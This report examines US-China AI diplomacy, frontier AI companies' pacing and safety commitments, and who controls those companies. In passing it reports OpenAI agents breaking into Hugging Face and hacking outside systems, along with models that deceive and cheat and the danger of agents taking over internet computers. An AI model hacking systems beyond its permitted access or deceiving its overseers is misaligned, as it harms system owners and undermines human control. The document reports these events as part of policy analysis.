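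Neither government has published the details needed to make the AI channel work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 memorandum that established that link had an annex specifying the cable route, the backup radio circuit and the teleprinters at each end. The public text on the AI channel is one sentence long and names no office that would answer.

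Even a rough version could be useful. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in the United States. If they had broken into a Chinese platform instead, Beijing would have had to work out whether it faced a runaway test or a deliberate operation by the American government, and a quick message from Washington might have settled the question. But the message would help only if Beijing believed it, and Washington would first have to learn about the incident from OpenAI. Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires developers to report incidents.

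It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since the September summit. The session inside the trade talks came before the leaders formally created the dialogue. Bessent said in November that the two countries had "begun that important work", but he was referring to the dialogue's creation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting that month, does not mention a November session.

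### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had discussed super intelligence and thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulations to control super intelligence and would not allow them. Because the guardrails are undefined, they are compatible with that position and almost any other.

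The Chinese account mentions no guardrails, though in it Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua's fuller Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". That phrase appears only in Trump's part of the text, while Xi's part uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The English version omits Trump's wish to cooperate on the technology. Xi had been asking for safeguards since at least September, so Beijing would have had good reason to announce a new safety agreement if it thought it had secured one.

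Bessent made a larger claim on American television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the promise in different ways. He said at one point that people must take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

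In practice, the broad version would cover an air-defence system that picks its own targets in seconds, while the narrow one would allow that system as long as an officer had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Both versions reach well beyond nuclear weapons, so on paper the understanding is an advance on the Lima statement. But the evidence for it is weaker, because it rests on an interview with an American treasury secretary, whereas both governments published the Lima statement.

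On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. None of its four points mentions AI or human control of the decision to launch. The declaration was the natural place to renew the Lima commitment and to bring in Russia, which, like the United States, has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

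### Tighter chip limits and a pact among allies

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies could rent the use of chips they weren't allowed to buy. Trump had recently loosened restrictions, letting American companies sell China more advanced chips in return for a share of the revenue, according to Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*. After the summit, Bessent said the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia, was still the best China could buy under licence. Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while the country built up its own supply.

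Also on November 16, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether a declaration on AI would disturb the coming summit. The United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed the declaration, apparently a pact among allies on supply chains. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, answered that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). She also said Beijing remained in contact with Washington about the summit, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026), and the summit went ahead on schedule.

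Bessent argued that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. His first point has some merit, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while pointing thousands of them at each other, and rivals need a crisis line more than friends do. Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, likewise expects the technology rivalry to continue even as relations between the two governments improve.

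The argument is stronger for a hotline than for a limit on AI development, because neither side could verify a limit without accounting for nearly all of the other's AI chips. Chinese commentators told Asia Times that further American restrictions would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, more of China's computing will run on chips that no American supplier sold or recorded, and counting them will depend more on Chinese cooperation. That would make the later agreement harder to verify, though the restrictions might still be worthwhile if they slow Chinese developers enough.

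### How the agreements measure up

Human control is the closest thing the two governments have to a shared goal. Xi asked for human control of AI in general, in Washington and again in Shenzhen, while the version Bessent reported covers only armed force. An outsider could not use either version to tell whether a particular model or weapon complied.

Washington and Beijing have each promised to hold a meeting and open a channel, and anyone will eventually be able to see whether they did. "Minimum guardrails" implies no comparably clear task, and neither government has promised to change anything its companies do.

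Nobody has proposed a way to verify the military understanding. Verification would be unusually hard because keeping a human involved means having that person exercise judgement, which inspectors can't check by counting equipment. Even if China let an American inspector into a command post, the inspector might watch an officer approve a strike without knowing whether the officer had examined the target or simply accepted the machine's recommendation.

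None of these understandings sets a penalty for a breach. Washington could in principle create one by offering China more chips if it complies and fewer if it doesn't. Instead, it has tightened and loosened the supply for reasons of trade and national security. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese companies lost access to computing power, and complying on AI safety would not have prevented the loss.

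The durability of the agreements depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that diplomacy between the heads of state was irreplaceable, and that communication between their officials needed to keep up. The Geneva talks show what can happen when one of the leaders leaves office. The recent midterm elections, which Zhu calls a humiliating setback for Trump's party, also left Congress under the control of Democrats, who have no stake in his understandings with Xi.

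*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) offers the strongest available standard for judging the dialogue and the channel, though it is a modest one. It quotes analysts who said the September summit mattered because it created working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. By that standard, the dialogue and the channel are worth having if officials use them. In Shenzhen, the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The plan could assign named officials and set fixed dates for work on AI, but the two sides haven't announced whether it will cover AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December.

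## Do the leading AI companies share a plan?

The leading American developers have made joint safety promises since 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of four of them publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. They have not agreed on how much to slow down, for how long, or who would verify the slowdown.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and invite outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

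Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. A company may protect its weights well without disclosing how, so a low score there means only that outsiders can't confirm it kept its promise.

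Sixteen companies made more demanding pledges at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included xAI and China's Zhipu, neither of which had made the White House commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to name the level of risk it considered intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

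In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. By that count, at least four of the original signatories still had none. Compliance was also disputed. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

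The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the companies have to a standing joint body for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members fund safety research, compare testing methods and, under a 2025 agreement, warn one another about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum can't order a member to change or delay a model.

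### A letter from inside the companies

The earlier promises barely addressed the speed of AI development. In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

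The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count showing that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the headcounts came from LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at a higher rate than other staff, and Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

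The employees were asking for the means to slow down later, and many of them had not decided whether anyone should slow down now. That helps explain why the companies could support them. Anthropic backed the letter outright. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that AI might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording was far too soft for a technology that he believes could wipe out humanity.

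The letter is good evidence that the companies had no plan, because the people who would have to carry one out wrote that the world lacks the tools. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether a slowdown would become necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

### Amodei's three steps, and who endorsed them

Less than seven weeks later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to start slowing down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones with little or no human work. Second, OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could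 take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
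2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean leaving enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weaker models of the time. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

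Anthropic committed itself to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Three rivals responded favourably, and their endorsements differ in substance:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". He called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised that "we will do the same", according to the full reply in Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*.
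- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and promised nothing.
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call to slow down, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Backing the call is less than accepting all three steps.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the episode as nine hours in which the four biggest AI labs set aside years of feuds. But the only firm commitment was Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators. His short reply did not mention limits agreed between companies or a deal with China.

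President Trump rejected the idea almost at once. He said pacing would give China an advantage, and on September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Three days later, Grech observed that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just taken. Musk had also signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on training the most powerful models, and he launched xAI that July.

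### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, the companies gave the Trump administration a joint promise that it could accept. Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that it asks each company to establish:

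1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
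4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Each layer is meant to catch failures in the others. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee might have helped in that case if the warnings had reached it and it had been able to overrule the chief executive. Whether a committee can do that depends on how each company is set up.

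The accord resembles the 2023 commitments in being voluntary, but it covers different ground.

| 2023 commitment | Nearest equivalent in the 2026 accord | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test models internally and externally before release | Controls during training and use, with internal and outside checks | Broader, and starts earlier |
| Share risk information with companies and governments | Regular meetings of the companies to set standards | Narrower |
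| Protect unreleased model weights | None in the four layers | Absent |
| Help outsiders find and report flaws | An outside auditor or evaluator | Deeper access for fewer people |
| Mark AI-generated content | None in the four layers | Absent |
| Publish models' abilities and limits | Reports to a board committee | Private instead of public |
| Study harms to society | None in the four layers | Absent |
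| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | None in the four layers | Absent |
| None | Stop models entering outside systems in unintended ways | New |
| None | Oversight by an independent board committee | New |

The accord is therefore better than the 2023 list on how companies manage dangerous models, but worse on informing the public about them. It appoints no regulator and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

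The companies also changed what they said about legislation. In 2023 they intended their promises to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and the signatories commit to them either way. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the agreement legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) found that people close to the agreement interpreted it in two ways. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which seemed to imply that little remained to be done.

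None of the four layers slows AI development, because a company could satisfy all of them and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. Seventeen days after endorsing a slower pace, the companies had signed a joint document about auditing.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei returned to the question of pace on November 30. He had concluded by then that voluntary steps needed legislation behind them, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five principles:

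1. Companies assess the risks of new frontier models. They would do so each time they start training one or begin using it internally, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, explains.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Embedded evaluators become a legal requirement.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
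5. The law provides for pacing the frontier as a whole.

The government would also gain the power to block risky training. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. This would give people time to examine the new model first.

Amodei opposes a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

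He also said Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve alignment. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Dozens of technical staff had moved from improving models to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

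As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasted this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributed the gap to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier.

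The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course was to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability, in which case the 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total. Amodei defends the period by saying that it may grow, and that a six-week delay in training is already "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay may be a serious disadvantage for one company and still be far too short to make the technology safe.

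### Who gains, and who should set the pace?

*AI leaders beg* reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself, often through rules that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. The charge has some basis. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and has a waiting period, so a law requiring both would disrupt it less than it would disrupt a company that has neither. An equal wait would also tend to keep the companies in their current order. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

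The terms of the proposal are his best answer. He wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and he says complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. A company seeking protection would more likely ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits. Sacks's objection also applies to the arrangement he prefers, because under the accord the companies meet to write the standards themselves.

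In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies the politics of technology, objects to the head of an AI company setting the terms at all. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that commercial ambition comes first, since the concern did not stop Anthropic from going public. He also argues that Amodei can revise his proposals whenever they get in the company's way.

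Karpf is most persuasive on embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He thinks pay would make this worse, because he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. A poorly paid evaluator would soon want to work there, while a well-paid one would depend on people who had invested in the company.

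Amodei's November proposal answers part of this by asking Congress to make evaluators mandatory. Funding remains a problem, but bank supervision suggests a solution. Banks pay fees that finance some of their own supervisors, and this can work because a bank can't choose or dismiss them. The law would need to give evaluators similar protection, and Anthropic's redactions, which Liam Byrne raised in Parliament, show why it would also need to protect their right to publish.

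OpenAI has accepted Karpf's general principle, saying in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that such choices should go through democratic processes. Legislators would still need the companies' help, because the companies have much of the technical knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a proposed federal framework, warns that there is no agreed method for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Under the framework, a government centre would develop the methods later with the companies it would be evaluating. A legal speed limit would face the same problem as soon as a developer disputed whether its new model was strong enough to trigger the wait.

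### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law is an obstacle to a deal among the companies. American and European law both prohibit competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices or deprive customers of better products. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic jointly promised to hold back their next models for three months, a regulator or a customer could argue that they had formed a cartel. The companies could defend the delay on safety grounds, but a court might not accept that defence.

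The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. Sharing a method for testing models, the sort of work the Frontier Model Forum does, is fairly safe. Agreeing on release dates or a maximum rate of improvement is much riskier, and those are the measures that would slow the field. Amodei conceded in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, also named antitrust among the difficulties.

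*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver, but companies cannot apply for one in Europe. Since 2004, companies there have generally had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption, with informal guidance at most. An American waiver would not bind European authorities, so companies that sell their models in both markets would still face legal risk in Europe.

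A legal limit on the pace of AI development would mostly avoid the competition law problem, because each company would be obeying the law and none would need an agreement with its rivals. A company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic has, but then it alone bears the disadvantages of the delay. The Trump administration opposes new rules on the pace of AI and leaves companies to police themselves. If they want to slow down together, that leaves them to agree on it among themselves, which is the approach most likely to break competition law.

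### Agreement without a plan

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the best case for taking the companies' agreement seriously. He signed the July letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, and he wanted the labs to start designing that coordination before the government got involved. Each chief executive now knows that the others have publicly admitted the problem, which makes it easier to propose a joint limit and more embarrassing to refuse one.

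It is still far from a coordinated plan. Only Anthropic has put numbers on "slower", and they apply only to itself. Hosting embedded evaluators is the one specific task that more than one company accepted that weekend, and those evaluators could eventually provide verification. But a company that abandoned the slowdown would face no penalty beyond criticism, and its promise would last only as long as its leaders wanted to keep it. Anthropic's proposed law could fill several of these gaps, but the endorsements from Altman, Hassabis and Musk don't cover it, because they came eleven weeks before Amodei published it.

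The companies are also acting differently. The day before Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next models and limit their use in AI research, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin noted. Anthropic will decide in January whether to delay its training run further, and its rivals have signed nothing that obliges them to wait too.

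## Who decides inside the companies?

The chief executive of any frontier developer could halt a training run or a release immediately, as Amodei did when he put off Anthropic's next run until January. The companies differ more in who could remove the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic each let a body with a public mission choose directors, while founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and xAI.

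| Developer | Who could halt a run or release | Who could remove that person | Votes and ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive; for releases, also the Foundation's safety committee | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | Foundation about 26% and Microsoft about 27% of the shares in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Chief executive | The board, most of which a trust can choose | Extra votes for the founders, planned in August 2026 |
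| Google DeepMind | Its head, or Alphabet's chief executive | Alphabet's board | Two founders with just over half the votes in 2025 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent | About 61% of the votes and 13% of the shares in 2025 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Nobody without his consent | About 79% of the votes at SpaceX before it bought xAI |
| Alibaba | Chief executive | The board, most of which senior managers nominate | One vote per share, but managers control nominations |

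### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. OpenAI has sold new shares since then, which will have diluted both stakes.

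The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, not from the size of its stake. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them, as long as the Foundation keeps those shares. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, points out that the power to remove directors is not exclusive. Others could dismiss a director, but only the Foundation could fill the seat. Microsoft can't appoint directors, although it owns about as much of the company as the Foundation does. Its leverage comes mainly from the computing it supplies.

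The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model. When the company makes decisions about safety and security, it must consider only its mission, as Not For Private Gain (2026) explained in a review of the new structure. The power to halt a release is unusually strong for people outside a company's management, but it applies late in a model's life. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system. The committee might be able to use its power to require risk reduction to stop a training run, but it would have to know about the danger in time.

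The two boards also overlap. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director, including Altman, sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at the US government's AI testing center, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Foundation directors who don't vote on the company's board can disagree with the company's directors without reversing a decision of their own.

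### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit tried to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had full legal control of the business, and investors had no right to choose directors. Its six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

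1. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision just before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
2. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The talks failed, and late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had co-founded the streaming site Twitch.
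3. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.
4. On Monday, employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed the letter. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
5. Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

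In March 2024, a law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they lost because they had no way to keep the company running without him. Nearly all the staff could leave, and Microsoft had both the money to employ them and the computers they would need. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed.

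The directors also made their task harder by saying so little about their reasons. Sutskever later testified that he had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, but the staff did not see it that weekend. A board that had prepared its case, told Microsoft in advance and had a successor ready might have won. The episode is strong evidence that a board's legal power to remove a founder can fail, but weaker evidence that no board could remove a popular one.

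Sutskever gave that testimony in a lawsuit by Musk, who helped found OpenAI and accused its leaders of abandoning the non-profit mission. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that a jury should hear the case. When Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's structure in September, the Foundation still had its powers over directors and safety.

The Foundation has more legal protection than the old board had, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware can now hold OpenAI to written terms. But it would probably face more pressure if it used its powers. Shareholders now own ordinary equity in a far more valuable company, whereas investors in the old structure had accepted a cap on their profits. Employees still own shares and can leave.

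### Anthropic's trust and its new shareholders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a non-profit parent. Anthropic says the Trust selects board members and advises the company on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. *The Filing*, published by thesythesis.ai, reports that the Trust has up to five independent trustees, gained its rights over the board in stages, and can ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The Trust can select a majority of the board, and a majority could dismiss Amodei. The trustees can't order a training run to stop themselves, so they would have to choose directors willing to do it.

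Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the Trust oppose management on a major decision, so its practical power is untested. When Anthropic first described the arrangement in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so it also matters who the shareholders are.

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on June 1, 2026, with a valuation of $965 billion. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that in August the company was preparing a class of stock with extra votes for Amodei and the other co-founders, to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic listed its shares in November.

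Extra votes for founders could help the Trust or weaken it. If those votes count towards the supermajority, the founders could stop impatient investors from stripping the trustees of their powers, but they would also need fewer allies to strip those powers themselves. In a dispute between the trustees and Amodei, Amodei would hold shares meant to protect the company's mission.

### Founders with most of the votes

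Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Demis Hassabis answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Pichai answers to the board. Alphabet's shares carry ten votes, one vote or none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the ten-vote shares, which gave them just over half of all votes in 2025. If they voted together, they could outvote all other shareholders and replace the board, and through it Pichai, without being executives themselves.

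Mark Zuckerberg can make decisions at Meta without anyone else's agreement. He is chairman and chief executive, and his shares carry ten votes each. The White House Accord calls for an independent board committee to ensure that safety problems get fixed. Zuckerberg could replace the members of such a committee at Meta, so its independence would depend on him.

Musk's position at xAI is similar. He founded it in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, but it had given up that status by May 2024. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Before the purchase, Musk held about 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and 79 percent of its votes. He also runs the carmaker Tesla, which develops its own AI. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law-review study of AI start-ups by Fan and Nguyen, examines his conflicts of interest as a separate topic. One remedy it discusses for AI start-ups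 is a mandatory board committee on security and safety. Such a committee could inform Musk and embarrass him, but it couldn't stop him without powers that he couldn't revoke.

Concentrated control has an advantage for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. Zuckerberg or Musk could stop a training run without fearing that shareholders would remove them, whereas a chief executive with dispersed owners might lose the job for it. But the decision then depends on one person's judgement, which may change.

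### Alibaba and the Chinese state

At Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership has the right to nominate a majority of the company's directors. Shareholders can take that right away only with 95 percent of the votes cast, so the managers are hard to remove.

Such protections mean little against the state, as the Chinese authorities showed in 2020. That October, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. In early November, the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing was expected to be the largest in history. Regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion the following April, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant; none of this required a vote by Alibaba's shareholders.

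The Communist Party also has quieter ways to exert influence. Chinese law requires companies to provide the conditions for party organisations to operate inside them. In January 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator took a 1 percent stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Such a stake, known as a "golden share", can bring a board seat and a say over content far out of proportion to its size. There is little public evidence that officials choose Alibaba's training runs or research methods. The party-state can almost certainly stop Alibaba's AI work, but it is much harder to tell from outside how often it redirects that work.

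### How much of the research people still do

An executive who can stop a training run may still leave much of the research behind it to AI. Anthropic says AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking this share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

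OpenAI instead measures how much AI its researchers use. Its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by September the agents' usage was worth roughly twice what OpenAI paid its researchers, not counting shares. The two companies' figures can't be compared, because Anthropic's depends on where the company draws the line between leading a piece of work and helping with it. Nobody has independently audited either company's figures.

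The agents are much better at some parts of the job than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, working without help, OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

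In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". The company says it now has an automated research "intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision.

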